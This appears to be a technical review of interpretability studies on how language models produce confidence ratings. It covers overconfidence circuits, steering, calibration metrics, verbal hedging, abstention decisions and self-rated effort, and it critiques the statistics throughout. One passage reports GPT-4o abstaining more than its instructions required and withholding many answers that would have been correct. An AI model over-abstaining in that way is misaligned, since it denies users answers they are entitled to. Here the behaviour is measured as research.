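The gradient measures how much D would change if b's input changed slightly. The difference in brackets measures how much a's output changed. If a's output moves by 2 units in a direction, and D rises by 0.5 per unit in that direction, the edge scores 1. A gradient measured at a single point can be close to zero even for an important component, so the method averages the gradient over five steps between the two sets of activations. Each component's score is the sum of its edges' scores, averaged over the selected questions.

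The top 3,000 edges are less than 0.6% of the total in either model. Keeping about that many recovered more than 70% of the difference in D between the two prompts. Removing the top 3,000 cut D by 74% to 79% in both models on PopQA and NQOpen. On PopQA, D fell from 10.05 to 2.13 in Qwen and from 4.79 to 1.23 in Llama, so high numbers still led, but by much less.

The most important components are in the middle and late layers. In Qwen, nine of the ten highest-scoring components on PopQA are MLPs, and eight of those are in layers 24 to 31 or layer 35. Llama's top ten include late MLPs and two attention heads, which are in layers 13 and 14 of its 28 layers. Eight of Qwen's top ten and seven of Llama's are also in the top ten for both other datasets.

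The two Llama heads are interesting because only attention can give the rating position information about the answer. They sit about halfway through Llama, and Gemma's rating position draws on the line break after the answer at a similar depth. The Llama heads might be reading a similar stored signal, though nobody seems to have checked.

The high-scoring MLPs in the last layers of Qwen (layer 35) and Llama (layer 27) are harder to interpret. Only the conversion to logits follows them, so they could raise D simply by making the tokens for high numbers more likely.

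Several of Llama's earliest MLPs also scored highly, but ablating them one at a time had no effect. Zhao and colleagues conclude that these MLPs only relay the signal. However, they intervened only at the rating position, so the early layers could still play a larger role at the answer itself. The concentration in later layers may partly reflect this choice of position.

### What the circuit responds to

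Zhao and colleagues also replaced Qwen's wrong answers on PopQA with three alternatives to the true answer, and repeated the search each time.

| Replacement | Example | Average change in D | Top-ten components shared with the original search |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | politician | −8.50 | 10 |
| Another wording of the true answer | political leader | −8.24 | 9 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 | 10 |
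| Unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 | 7 |

A different wrong answer lowered the model's confidence almost as much as the correct answer did, and tests with either answer identified the same ten components. The researchers conclude that "the model is confident in what it said, not in what is true".

The circuit has a large effect on the rating, but in these cases it doesn't distinguish true answers from false ones. A rating can therefore have a well-identified internal cause that isn't an estimate of whether the answer is correct.

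The simplest explanation is that these components raise the rating when the model itself favours the answer. Such a signal would be useful if the model's favoured answers were usually right, but on PopQA they are usually wrong. One could test this by checking whether D falls further for replacements to which the model assigns lower probability.

This conclusion is limited, though, because the search used only questions on which the true answer lowered confidence, so it was bound to find components that don't favour the truth. On questions where the true answer raised confidence, the researchers found a different circuit, with more attention heads and none of the original top ten components. They treat this as evidence that the first circuit is specific to overconfidence. The result also suggests that other parts of the model raise the rating for true answers, at least sometimes.

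Every rating involves choosing among the same numbers at the same position, so components that faithfully converted an estimate of correctness into a number would also be the same across datasets. The overlap between datasets therefore doesn't show that the circuit ignores the model's uncertainty, contrary to what Zhao and colleagues suggest. The circuit varies somewhat with the wording of the request. When the prompt asked how likely the answer was to be accurate, replacing the answer lowered D by 3.35 instead of 7.07, and only six of the top ten components stayed the same.

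Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, attribute overconfidence to ratings that depend too little on the model's answer, seemingly the opposite of Zhao and colleagues' explanation. They found that a model's ratings for right and wrong answers to the same question usually had almost the same distribution, but differed greatly on a minority of questions. The two explanations are compatible because Zhao and colleagues chose questions on which changing the answer had a large effect.

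A model's confidence in an answer also depends on whether the conversation attributes the answer to the model or to the user. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, six open models rated MMLU answers 16 to 27 percentage points higher on average, depending on the rating method, when the answers were attributed to the model. For GPT-5.2 the difference was 8 to 22 points. This "ownership bias" can't explain the drops in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, where the replacement still appeared as the model's own answer. It would raise confidence separately, whatever the answer says.

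Post-training, which turns a text predictor into a chat assistant, probably makes the problem worse. In the same study of ownership bias, models that stated their confidence as a percentage had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.17 to 0.52 before post-training and 0.41 to 0.71 afterwards in the chat format. The error was already large in most of the original models, so post-training can't be its only source.

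### Did changing the circuit make the ratings more informative?

Zhao and colleagues then tried to correct the ratings by changing the top ten components at the rating position. In one method, mean ablation, they replaced each component's output with its average from the altered prompts. In the other, they subtracted α times the average difference between each component's output in the original and altered prompts. They estimated these averages from a small set of overconfident wrong answers but tested the methods on all the questions, including those the model had answered correctly.

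Mean ablation reduced Llama's ECE on PopQA from 0.570 to 0.018, a drop of 97%. But as the constant rating of 60 showed, ECE can be zero even when ratings carry no information about individual answers. If a model's accuracy is p and it always gives that rating, a share p of its answers each has a squared error of (1 − p)², and the rest each have p². The Brier score of a constant rating is therefore

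p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

This test requires the models' accuracy. Llama's average confidence rating on PopQA was about 77% before the intervention. If Llama was overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE of 0.570 implies an accuracy of about 20%. Qwen's average rating was about 66%, and the same calculation gives an accuracy of about 17%.

| PopQA | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
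| Llama, unchanged | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Llama, mean ablation | 0.018 | 0.161 |
| Llama, steering with α = 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| *Constant rating of 20%, accuracy 20%* | *0* | *0.160* |
| Qwen, unchanged | 0.492 | 0.430 |
| Qwen, mean ablation | 0.295 | 0.244 |
| Qwen, steering with α = 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.130 |
| Qwen, steering with α = 0.8 | 0.170 | 0.170 |
| *Constant rating of 17%, accuracy 17%* | *0* | *0.141* |
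| *Constant rating of 0%, accuracy 17%* | *0.170* | *0.170* |

Llama's best-calibrated result is almost exactly what a constant rating of 20% would give. The ratings might still have varied within a narrow range and been slightly higher for right answers, but neither score is evidence that they carried any information about individual answers.

When Qwen is steered with α = 0.8, its ECE and Brier score are both 0.170. The paper lists this as a 65.5% improvement in ECE, but matching scores are what one would expect if Qwen had given every answer a confidence of 0, because both would then equal its accuracy.

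With α = 0.5, both models' Brier scores were lower than a constant rating would give, so their ratings must have carried some information about which answers were right. But the original ratings may have carried that information too. Suppose a model gets two of ten answers right, and rates the right ones 90 and the wrong ones 75. Its Brier score is 0.452. Subtracting 60 from every rating lowers the score to 0.116, below the 0.16 for a constant rating of 20. The AUROC is 1 both before and after, so the subtraction added no information.

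Zhao and colleagues report only calibration curves, ECE and Brier scores, not AUROC before and after the intervention, which would show whether the ratings had become better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Their results are therefore good evidence that the circuit controls how high the ratings are, but not that it was keeping information about correctness out of them. ECE can also be greatly reduced without access to the model's internals. Platt scaling, which fits a simple curve from ratings to accuracy using answers already marked right or wrong, gave Llama an ECE of 0.008 on PopQA.

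The gains on MMLU were smaller. A constant rating equal to the model's accuracy, p, has a Brier score of p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. Qwen's best Brier score on MMLU was 0.263, so a constant rating would have done better. Llama's best was 0.242, which beats a constant rating by at most 0.008.

The same test applies to the remedy proposed in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, which is to present the model's answer as the user's before asking for a rating. The models rated all four options for each MMLU question, so exactly a quarter of the rated answers were right, and a constant rating of 25% would have a Brier score of 0.1875. In the ordinary chat format, the six models' percentages scored between 0.25 and 0.70, averaging about 0.55. Attributing the answers to the user lowered the average by about 0.20, to about 0.35, which is a large improvement but still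 well above the constant's score.

### Confidence expressed in words

Models also express confidence through their wording. "Hmm, maybe Canberra" conveys more doubt than "Canberra". Ji and colleagues had a larger model score the doubt in each answer. They then averaged the activations at the last token of questions that led to hedged answers, did the same for questions that led to unhedged answers, and used the difference as a direction for verbal uncertainty. Adding this direction to the activations made Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B hedge more, and subtracting it made them hedge less. A direction derived from TriviaQA also worked on NQOpen and PopQA.

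They compared this verbal uncertainty with semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it answers the same question repeatedly. Answers with the same meaning form a group, and if group k contains a share p_k of the answers, the entropy is

−Σ_k p_k ln p_k

The entropy is 0 if all ten answers are "Canberra", and about 1.03 if five are "Canberra", three "Sydney" and two "Melbourne". If hedging reflected this uncertainty, it should increase with entropy. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between the two was 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.38 on NQOpen and 0.05 on PopQA.

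Part of this gap comes from refusals. A model that answers "I don't know" every time expresses a lot of doubt, but its answers all mean the same thing, so their entropy is low. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a real mismatch. Llama refused 43% of the PopQA questions but only 5% of the TriviaQA questions, which may explain much of the difference between the two correlations. Refusals can't account for the whole gap, because the models also gave many unhedged wrong answers to questions on which their answers varied widely.

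To close the gap, the researchers added the direction when they detected a likely wrong answer, and added it more strongly when entropy was high relative to hedging. Llama's rate of confident wrong answers fell from 32.4% to 22.3% on average across the three datasets. Its refusals rose from 19.1% to 27.9%, and its right answers fell from 48.5% to 46.4%. As in Miao and Ungar's steering experiment, the researchers supplied the estimate and the model only expressed it. Adding random vectors instead produced about three quarters of the reduction in confident wrong answers on TriviaQA, but 40% or less on the other two datasets.

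In their study of Qwen3-4B's answers to questions about short stories, Mazzaccara and colleagues also found more specific causes of hedging. They used transcoders, which approximate an MLP with many units called features, only a few of which are active at a time. They looked for features whose activity differed between certain and uncertain cases and that pushed the model towards words such as "is" or "might".

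Uncertainty depended on a small set of these features. When the researchers suppressed the top 20, the share of unsettled stories on which the model correctly expressed uncertainty fell from 99% to 0%. Suppressing the top 20 certainty features had no effect on its certain answers. The researchers conclude that the model is certain by default, that many shared features support this certainty, and that the uncertainty features have to override it.

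Strengthening the 20 uncertainty features corrected verbal overconfidence in 32 of 34 answers. It also changed 30 of 82 wrongly confident answers to "I don't know" when the prompt allowed that response, and it improved accuracy in Chinese and Italian. These results support Ji and colleagues' finding that a model has a general internal control for expressing uncertainty that isn't tied to one phrase.

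That control barely affected the model's ratings. When the model had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, strengthening the same features moved only 1 of 241 overconfident ratings below 5, because the model had assigned "5" an average probability of 0.95 in these cases. Evidence about what makes a model hedge therefore may not explain its numerical ratings.

A default towards certainty could be compatible with the compact circuit that Zhao and colleagues describe, because the two studies count different things. Nine of the top ten components in Qwen2.5-3B are whole MLPs, a quarter of all the MLPs in the model, and a transcoder would divide each of them into many features. High ratings in that model could therefore also come from a broad default, even though the list of components is short.

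## Does verbal confidence track truth or readiness to stand by an answer?

If a model rates its confidence in "Canberra" at 90 because it has evaluated the answer as probably true, that evaluation should also make it more willing to give the answer to a user. But the rating could instead mainly reflect that willingness, in which case it would predict what the model does with an answer better than whether the answer is right.

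### Confidence and the decision to answer

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran and colleagues studied abstention, a model's choice to withhold an answer. They used 1,000 factual questions in four phases:

- In Phase 1, the model chooses one of four options and can't abstain. The researchers record its log-probability confidence in that option. In a separate run, they show the model its answer and ask for a confidence rating.
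- In Phase 2, the same questions come with a fifth option, which is to abstain. The prompt warns that some questions may have no correct option, although they all do.
- In Phase 3, the researchers steer Gemma 3 27B while it makes this choice.
- In Phase 4, the prompt tells the model to abstain if its confidence is below a threshold, which the researchers vary from 0 to 100.

GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer. When it could abstain, it did so on 56.6% of them and got 69.1% of the rest right, so it withheld many answers that would have been correct.

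The researchers modelled these decisions with a logistic regression:

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β_C · confidence + β_D · difficulty)))

Confidence here is the log-probability confidence from Phase 1, and difficulty is the share of 20 GPT-4o runs that got the question right. For a question of average difficulty, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of 77%, and β_C was about −5. On such questions, GPT-4o would therefore abstain about 34% of the time at a confidence of 90% and about 79% at 50%.

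Confidence predicted abstention much better than the question's difficulty, its wording, or how easily a Wikipedia search found relevant text. But it still left most of what determined the decision unexplained. Its pseudo-R² was only 0.106, on a scale where 0 is no better than knowing the overall abstention rate and 1 is perfect prediction.

Phase 4 showed that the decision to answer or abstain also depends on a policy that instructions can change. The threshold and the model's confidence affected the decision about equally. GPT-4o was more cautious than its instructions required. When its confidence was 80% and the threshold was about 46%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer.

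The verbal confidence ratings from Phase 1 also predicted whether a model would abstain. In all four models tested (GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B), adding these ratings improved the predictions even after accounting for log-probability confidence and difficulty. The two kinds of confidence correlated at only 0.3 to 0.4, and verbal confidence was worse than log-probability confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones.

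### Did steering change confidence or the decision itself?

To build a steering direction for Phase 3, Kumaran and colleagues calculated a margin for each question that Gemma had answered correctly in Phase 2:

m = (probability of the best answer option) − (probability of abstaining)

They subtracted the average activations of 25 low-margin cases from those of 25 high-margin cases, and added the difference to the model's activations at the last token of the prompt. Without steering, the model abstained 28.2% of the time. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, the abstention rate rose to 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence and fell to 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. The added vector's length was never more than 6% of the residual stream vector's length.

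That is a large effect from a small change, but the margin already includes the probability of abstaining, the behaviour the experiment measures. The best answer had an average probability of 0.64 in the high-margin cases and 0.29 in the low-margin cases, while abstaining had 0.12 and 0.27. Abstaining therefore accounts for nearly a third of the difference in margin. The direction may partly represent an upcoming "5", the number of the abstention option, and the researchers add it where the model chooses a number. They deliberately took the direction from Phase 2 to match the setting in which they used it, but this makes the result harder to interpret.

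The same problem is worse in the mediation analysis. It attributes 67.1% of the effect of steering to a change in confidence and 26.2% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. But it measures the change in confidence by the change in the margin. Gemma always output its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when the margin was negative. The analysis therefore finds that steering changed abstention largely by changing the quantity that determines abstention. A direction that only raised the logit of "5" could produce much the same result.

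The experiment shows that a direction in the middle layers controls whether Gemma abstains. To show that confidence controls abstention, researchers would need a direction built before the model could abstain.

### A gap between predicting decisions and predicting truth

Kumaran later built such a direction in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, which also examines what verbal confidence measures. The paper's experimental design comes from studies in which rats judged a mixture of smells and then chose whether to keep waiting for a reward or give up and start again.

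The model first answers a question. It then sees the question and its answer in two more separate runs. In one, it rates its confidence, and in the other, it decides whether to output the answer to a user or abstain. The rating prompt doesn't mention abstention. The study tests eight models on up to four benchmarks each, counting Qwen 3 235B with and without reasoning as two models.

Kumaran defines the decision–truth gap as

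gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness

The AUROC for abstention is the chance that a randomly chosen answer the model keeps has a higher rating than a randomly chosen answer it withholds. Here are the results for the four models without reasoning on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, using the ten labelled classes for the ratings:

| Model | Verbal confidence: correctness | Verbal confidence: abstention | Log-probability: correctness | Log-probability: abstention |
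|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

Gemma 4's confidence ratings barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but they distinguished fairly well between answers it would keep and those it would withhold.

Across 46 combinations of model, benchmark, rating format and abstention prompt, the average gap for verbal confidence was +0.16. The average gap for log-probability confidence, available in 23 combinations, was close to zero. The 46 results aren't independent, because many reuse the same ratings with a different abstention prompt. Still, the gap for verbal confidence was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations with reasoning models, so it doesn't depend on one or two unusual cases.

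The gap for log-probability confidence varied somewhat around its average. On SimpleQA it was +0.14 in Gemma 3 and +0.10 in GPT-4o, where log-probability confidence also predicted abstention better than the labelled rating did. A gap is therefore more typical of verbal confidence, but it also occurs with log-probability confidence.

Kumaran also repeated the decisions without the prompt's warning to be careful. GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72% to 35%, while the gaps stayed mostly positive. The model was far readier to give its answers without the warning, but the ratings were the same in both cases. The ratings can therefore be used to rank answers by how ready the model is to give them, but not to measure that readiness in absolute terms.

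### Two explanations of the gap

A confidence rating can predict abstention better than it predicts correctness, even if it only estimates whether the answer is true. Suppose a model rates each answer by its estimated chance of being right and withholds every answer rated below 70. The ratings then predict abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. If the estimates are poor, their AUROC for correctness might be only 0.6, a gap of +0.4.

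Kumaran therefore compares two accounts, and in both the model abstains when its confidence rating is low. In the truth-only account, the rating is a signal about the answer's correctness plus random noise. In the commitment account, the rating also contains a component that affects whether the model abstains but is unrelated to correctness.

To choose between them, Kumaran removes from the rating whatever it shares with log-probability confidence, which stands in for the truth signal because it predicted correctness best in the models without reasoning. A regression predicts each rating from log-probability confidence, and the residual is what remains:

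residual = rating − (a + b · log-probability confidence)

If the regression predicts 0.80 for an answer that the model rated 0.95, the residual is 0.15. Kumaran argues that under the truth-only account the residual is noise and should predict nothing, while under the commitment account it should predict whether the model abstains but not whether its answer is correct.

Across the eight combinations of model and benchmark without reasoning, the residuals of the labelled ratings had a median AUROC of 0.64 for abstention and 0.49 for correctness. Kumaran expects this pattern from the commitment account. In some cases, the pattern was weak. For example, on SimpleQA, removing the shared part lowered the AUROC for abstention from 0.71 to 0.54 for GPT-4o's labelled ratings and from 0.61 to 0.51 for Gemma 4's 0–100 ratings.

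The bigger difficulty is that the truth-only account can make the same prediction. If the model abstains when its rating is low, any noise that lowers the rating also makes abstention more likely. The noise then predicts abstention but not correctness. For example, suppose the truth signal and the noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, and the model withholds half its answers. The noise alone predicts abstention with an AUROC of 0.83 and correctness with one of 0.50. Kumaran's prediction holds only if the noise affects the number the model outputs but not its decision.

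The residuals show that ratings and decisions share something that is missing from the log-probabilities and doesn't track correctness. It could be a disposition to commit, as Kumaran proposes, or a consistent error in the model's estimate of correctness. If a model overestimates how likely answers with familiar names are to be correct, it will rate them too highly and keep them too often, even without a separate signal for commitment.

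In several combinations, the residual predicted correctness worse than chance, so answers with lower residuals were more often right. Kumaran takes this as further evidence against the truth-only account, reasoning that the residual can't be extra information about truth. But tied ratings can produce the same reversal. When many answers have the same rating, their residuals differ only because the regression subtracts more from answers with higher log-probability confidence, so the residual ranks them in reverse order of that confidence.

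The clearest example is Gemma 4's ratings from 0 to 100 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, where 98.6% of the ratings were exactly 100. Log-probability confidence had an AUROC of about 0.79 for correctness on this benchmark, so reversing its order would give about 0.21. The residual had nearly the same AUROC, 0.215. Gemma 4's labelled ratings on SimpleQA were probably mostly tied too, since they averaged about 0.93 and the top class counts as 0.95. Such ties would lower the residuals' AUROC for both outcomes, so the ratings may contain slightly more extra information about correctness than the median of 0.49 suggests.

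For reasoning models, the residuals are harder to interpret because log-probability confidence is a poor proxy for the truth signal. By the end of its reasoning, a model often assigns nearly all the probability to one option. In four of the seven combinations where both measures were available, verbal confidence separated right from wrong answers better than log-probability confidence did. In those cases, subtracting log-probability confidence can't remove all the information about correctness from verbal confidence.

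Some reasoning models' ratings also tracked correctness fairly well. GPT-oss-120B's ratings on MMLU-Pro, for example, had an AUROC of 0.78 for correctness and 0.96 for abstention. A rating can therefore predict abstention much better than correctness and still help someone judge which answers are right.

### The state just after the answer

Gemma 3's confidence rating depends partly on a signal stored just after its answer, so Kumaran checked whether activations at the same position in Gemma 4 31B predict its later decision to withhold the answer. Kumaran trained one probe to predict whether each of 2,000 SimpleQA answers was correct, and another to predict whether the model would later withhold it. The activations came from a run that ended with the answer, so the abstention prompt could not have affected them.

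The decision probe reached an AUROC of 0.94 at layer 38, while the correctness probe levelled off at 0.66. Together, the three behavioural measures (both kinds of rating and log-probability confidence) predicted the decision with an AUROC of about 0.82. The activations therefore contained information about the decision that was missing from all three measures. In Gemma 3 27B, the decision probe scored 0.95 and the correctness probe scored 0.64.

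The difference between 0.94 and 0.66 is weaker evidence than it looks. The decision is the model's own output, and without random sampling it is fully determined by the question, the answer and the abstention prompt. Correctness depends on facts that the model may not have learned. So even if the model based its decisions only on its estimate of the truth, its activations would predict those decisions better than they predict the truth.

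The decision probe's high score also doesn't mean that the model has already decided whether to abstain, because the model hasn't yet been told that it can. The probe may only have learned which features will later determine the choice.

As a control, Kumaran trained the same probes at the last token of the question, where they scored only 0.68 for the decision and 0.53 for correctness. But that token comes before the four options, so the increase may come partly from reading them. In the four-phase study, activations just before the answer explained 39% of the variance in Gemma 3's verbal confidence, while those at the end of the question explained almost none. In multiple-choice tasks, then, much of the information appears after the model has read the options but before it has chosen one.

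Kumaran also found that answers fell into two clear clusters along the decision probe's direction. The smaller cluster held 15.7% of answers, close to the 15.3% that Gemma 4 withheld. Kumaran concludes that the state is nearly categorical, more like "keep" or "withhold" than a degree of confidence, which would distinguish it from a graded estimate of truth. However, a probe with thousands of weights can force its own training examples into two clusters, so the clustering needs to be checked with a direction fitted on different questions. The AUROC of 0.94 avoids this problem because it was measured on questions left out of the probe's training. The two probes' weights were again almost perpendicular, but as with Miao and Ungar's probes, this doesn't show that their outputs are unrelated.

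### Steering with the rating's own direction

To test whether the state affects the decision, Kumaran computed a rating direction by subtracting the average activations of 100 low-rated answers from those of 100 high-rated ones at the post-answer position, and computed a second direction the same way from log-probability confidence. The two partly overlapped, with a cosine of 0.35 to 0.48 in layers 31 to 40 of Gemma 4, so Kumaran removed the part of the rating direction that lay along the log-probability direction to isolate what was specific to the rating. Both directions come from activations recorded before the model could abstain, so they avoid the problem with the margin in the earlier study.

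Kumaran then added the rating-specific direction at the last token of the abstention prompt, on 200 questions that had not been used to build it. The added vector was 12% as long as the residual stream vector. Steering towards low confidence raised the abstention rate, and steering towards high confidence lowered it by less. Kumaran suggests that the second effect was smaller because Gemma 4 already withheld few answers. The paper graphs these changes but gives no percentages. Steering along the part specific to log-probability confidence also changed the abstention rate.

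The paper compares confidence steering with no steering and with steering along the log-probability direction. It describes no test with random directions of the same length. This matters because Gemma 4 rarely abstained, so almost any disturbance that made its choice less predictable could have raised the abstention rate. The fall in abstention under high-confidence steering is harder to explain this way, but it was the smaller effect. Kumaran used the smallest steering strength that reliably changed behaviour.

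If the effect survives that control, it will show that something specific to verbal confidence also influences the decision to abstain, but both accounts predict this. A model that bases both its rating and its decision on an estimate of whether its answer is true would respond to steering in the same way as one with a separate signal for commitment.

### Two judgements of the same visible answer

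A more mundane reason ratings might predict decisions so well is that the two prompts are almost identical until their final instructions. Both show the model a question, the options and an answer, and tell it that it gave that answer earlier. An answer that looks odd or familiar will affect both responses. Log-probability confidence comes from a different task, in which the model chooses an answer without being shown one it gave earlier. Verbal confidence may therefore have a larger gap partly because rating an answer and deciding whether to keep it are similar tasks. The prompts overlap even more for reasoning models, because both also include the model's written reasoning.

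The four-phase study provides some evidence that this isn't the complete explanation. In its second phase, the model chose again among four answers and an option to abstain, without seeing its earlier answer. Verbal confidence still predicted abstention beyond what log-probability confidence could. The link between ratings and decisions therefore doesn't require the model to see the same answer both times, although we can't tell from this how much of the +0.16 gap would remain if it didn't.

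Another way to test the idea is to ask the model to judge the visible answer without involving the question of giving it to anyone. If confidence ratings also predict that judgement better than they predict whether the answer is correct, the gap isn't specific to commitment.

### Checking and correcting answers

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma to judge its own trivia answers with a "Y" or "N". The prompt didn't mention a user or the possibility of withholding the answer.

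Verbal confidence predicted these verdicts with an AUROC of 0.80 and the correctness of the answers with an AUROC of 0.74. For log-probability confidence, the AUROCs were 0.67 and 0.76. With the verdict in place of abstention, the same gap as before is +0.06 for verbal confidence and about −0.1 for log-probability confidence. The contrast between the two measures therefore appears even when the model is judging truth. The sizes of these gaps aren't comparable with those from the abstention study, because the questions were different and the model had to produce an answer instead of choosing one.

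This suggests that "readiness to commit" is too narrow a description of verbal confidence. Verbal confidence seems to track the model's own judgement of whether an answer is correct, which can be far from accurate. The decision to abstain may depend on the same judgement.

The activations fit this description. A probe trained at the post-answer position to predict Gemma's verdict had a correlation of 0.91 with the strength of the verdict (the log-probability of "Y" minus that of "N"), 0.60 with verbal confidence and 0.46 with actual correctness. We would expect the probe to match verdicts best because it was trained on them. But the 0.46 correlation shows that the state just after the answer also carries information about truth. The patching results for this position suggest that the model can use that information.

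After each verdict, the researchers asked Gemma for the correct answer, which raised its accuracy from 75.5% to 79.2%. Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of those it had accepted, but only about a third of the changed wrong answers became right. Verbal confidence predicted which ones barely better than chance (an AUROC of 0.52), while a probe at the post-answer position reached 0.61. Gemma's internal state at that position therefore contains a little information about whether it can find the right answer, most of which is missing from its ratings.

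The most direct evidence for a truth-related signal comes from answers that Gemma hadn't given. For 1,929 of the questions, Kumaran and colleagues had GPT-4o write wrong answers of three kinds, and presented them to Gemma as "the candidate's answer":

| Answer shown | Share accepted as correct | Average verbal confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible wrong answer | 31% | 0.31 |
| Related but clearly wrong answer | 11% | 0.12 |
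| Unrelated wrong answer | 2% | 0.06 |

Gemma accepted 59% of its own wrong answers to these questions, and at least 97% of right answers. Its ratings of the candidate's answers can't reflect readiness to stand by its own earlier answers, but they still fall steeply as the candidate's answers become less plausible. The simplest explanation is that Gemma evaluates how well an answer fits the question, regardless of who gave it.

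The comparison with Gemma's own mistakes isn't quite fair, though. Gemma could answer most of these questions correctly, so it had a right answer to compare with the candidate's. Its own mistakes come from questions on which its knowledge had already failed. The same evaluation could therefore work well on other people's mistakes but badly on its own.

Researchers could test whether ratings track truth or readiness to commit by changing how much harm a mistake would do before asking for the rating. If the prompt says that a wrong answer will do serious harm, a model should become less ready to give its answer, but the answer is no less likely to be true. Ratings that fell under such a warning would support the view that they track readiness to commit. The rating prompts in both abstention studies mention no such harm, so these studies can't show whether the ratings would fall.

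## Do ratings of effort and ability correspond to anything inside the model?

Researchers can also ask a model to rate the effort it spent answering "Canberra" or its ability to answer similar questions. They can compare a confidence rating with whether the answer is right. It is less obvious what to compare an effort rating with, because a transformer passes every token through the same layers. It therefore does about the same amount of computation per token for the capital of Australia as for an olympiad problem, apart from some extra work for attention when the text is long.

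An effort rating could still reflect several things:

- The number of tokens the model generated. This varies a great deal in models that write out their reasoning before answering.
- An internal estimate of how hard the problem is for the model.
- A learned association. People write that long proofs are exhausting and that naming a capital is easy, so a model could output 8 for the proof and 1 for the capital whatever happened during the run.

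### What ratings of effort and ability predict

Bhattacharyya and colleagues collected ratings from 12 models, from small open ones with 3 billion parameters to Claude 4.5 Sonnet. They divided 38 tasks, ranging from naming chemical elements to competition programming, into a standard set and a hard set. After answering, each model described what it had felt during the task, then rated its effort, understanding, ability and confidence, how pleasant the task was, and how the task affected its goals and self-esteem. The researchers asked how much effort the model "expended" because they thought that asking how much the task required would only measure the task's difficulty, but a model may still treat the two questions as the same.

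They then tested how well each rating predicted wrong answers, reversing the effort scale so that low effort predicted success. Effort and ability were usually the best predictors. On standard tasks, the best rating's AUROC was on average 10.1 percentage points higher than that of confidence for proprietary models and 8.4 points higher for open ones. On hard tasks, the gains were 6.7 and 8.9 points, respectively. The three ratings about feelings and goals added little.

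These gains are somewhat inflated because they come from choosing the best of seven ratings after seeing the results. Confidence is one of the seven, so the gain over confidence can't be negative. In another of the paper's comparisons, which uses effort throughout, effort's average AUROC across 17 overlapping task categories was less than 2 points higher than confidence's (0.682 versus 0.664).

That small average hides a large split between reasoning and recall. Three other language models sorted the tasks into categories by majority vote, with these results:

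| Type of task | Confidence | Effort | Best rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural knowledge | 0.681 | 0.769 | Effort |
| Slow, deliberate thinking | 0.638 | 0.722 | Effort |
| Quick, intuitive thinking | 0.697 | 0.665 | Ability (0.718) |
| Factual knowledge | 0.825 | 0.683 | Ability (0.856) |

This makes sense under all three interpretations of effort. A model that wrongly answers that Australia's capital is Sydney generates no more tokens than one that answers Canberra, and the question looks no harder.

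Bhattacharyya and colleagues also measured what effort adds to confidence, using the logarithm of the likelihood, L, that a logistic regression assigns to the actual outcomes:

added pseudo-R² = (log L_confidence+effort − log L_confidence) / |log L_null|

L_null comes from a model that uses only the overall error rate. For open models, effort ratings added as much as 0.11 on standard tasks and 0.14 on hard ones. For proprietary models, the gains were below 0.05 on standard tasks but larger on hard ones, where ability ratings added 0.115 for Claude. These gains are substantial, since 0.2 counts as a good fit on this scale.

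Effort ratings may have an advantage because models use more of the scale for them. Across all the models, 37.3% of confidence ratings were 10, the maximum, but only 6.0% of effort ratings were 1, the equivalent end of the effort scale. A model that gives two answers a confidence of 10 can still give them different effort ratings. This would make effort ratings more useful to a developer even if nothing inside the model specifically represents effort.

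The researchers also report that effort ratings are better calibrated than confidence ratings, but this result depends on converting each effort rating into a chance of success. An effort rating of 9 is not itself a prediction that the answer is probably wrong.

### How much comes from the question?

A rating can easily look informative when many tasks are pooled, because it can predict many of the errors just by identifying the task. For example, Bhattacharyya and colleagues used four representative tasks to compare ratings of effort and ability with more elaborate ways of asking for confidence. Average accuracy across models was 89% on causal reasoning, 60% on reading comprehension, 57% on unscrambling words and 4% on the pronunciation of Japanese characters. A rating that ranked the four tasks correctly by accuracy but gave every question within a task the same number would have an AUROC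 of about 0.8. The highest AUROC in the comparison was 0.89.

The ratings do much worse within single tasks. In a regression on the AUROC of the best rating for each model and task, the typical value was about 0.64 for tasks that need conceptual knowledge, 0.65 for procedural knowledge and 0.73 for factual knowledge. Picking the best of seven ratings each time inflates these figures.

The paper's most useful check compares the ratings with an outside model's judgment of each question's difficulty. The outside model, Claude Opus 4.7, was given only the question. The table shows how much pseudo-R² each rating adds to a baseline containing the prompt and response lengths, and to a separate baseline containing the outside model's estimate of how hard the question is for a language model.

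| Tasks and baseline | Effort | Ability | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, lengths | 0.088 | 0.061 | 0.058 |
| Standard, outside difficulty estimate | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| Hard, lengths | 0.083 | 0.072 | 0.067 |
| Hard, outside difficulty estimate | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.011 |

Bhattacharyya and colleagues emphasise that the ratings mostly remain statistically significant after this control. But about nine tenths of effort's contribution disappears, and effort no longer outperforms confidence. A capable model that reads the question but not the answer can therefore predict most of what effort ratings predict about errors.

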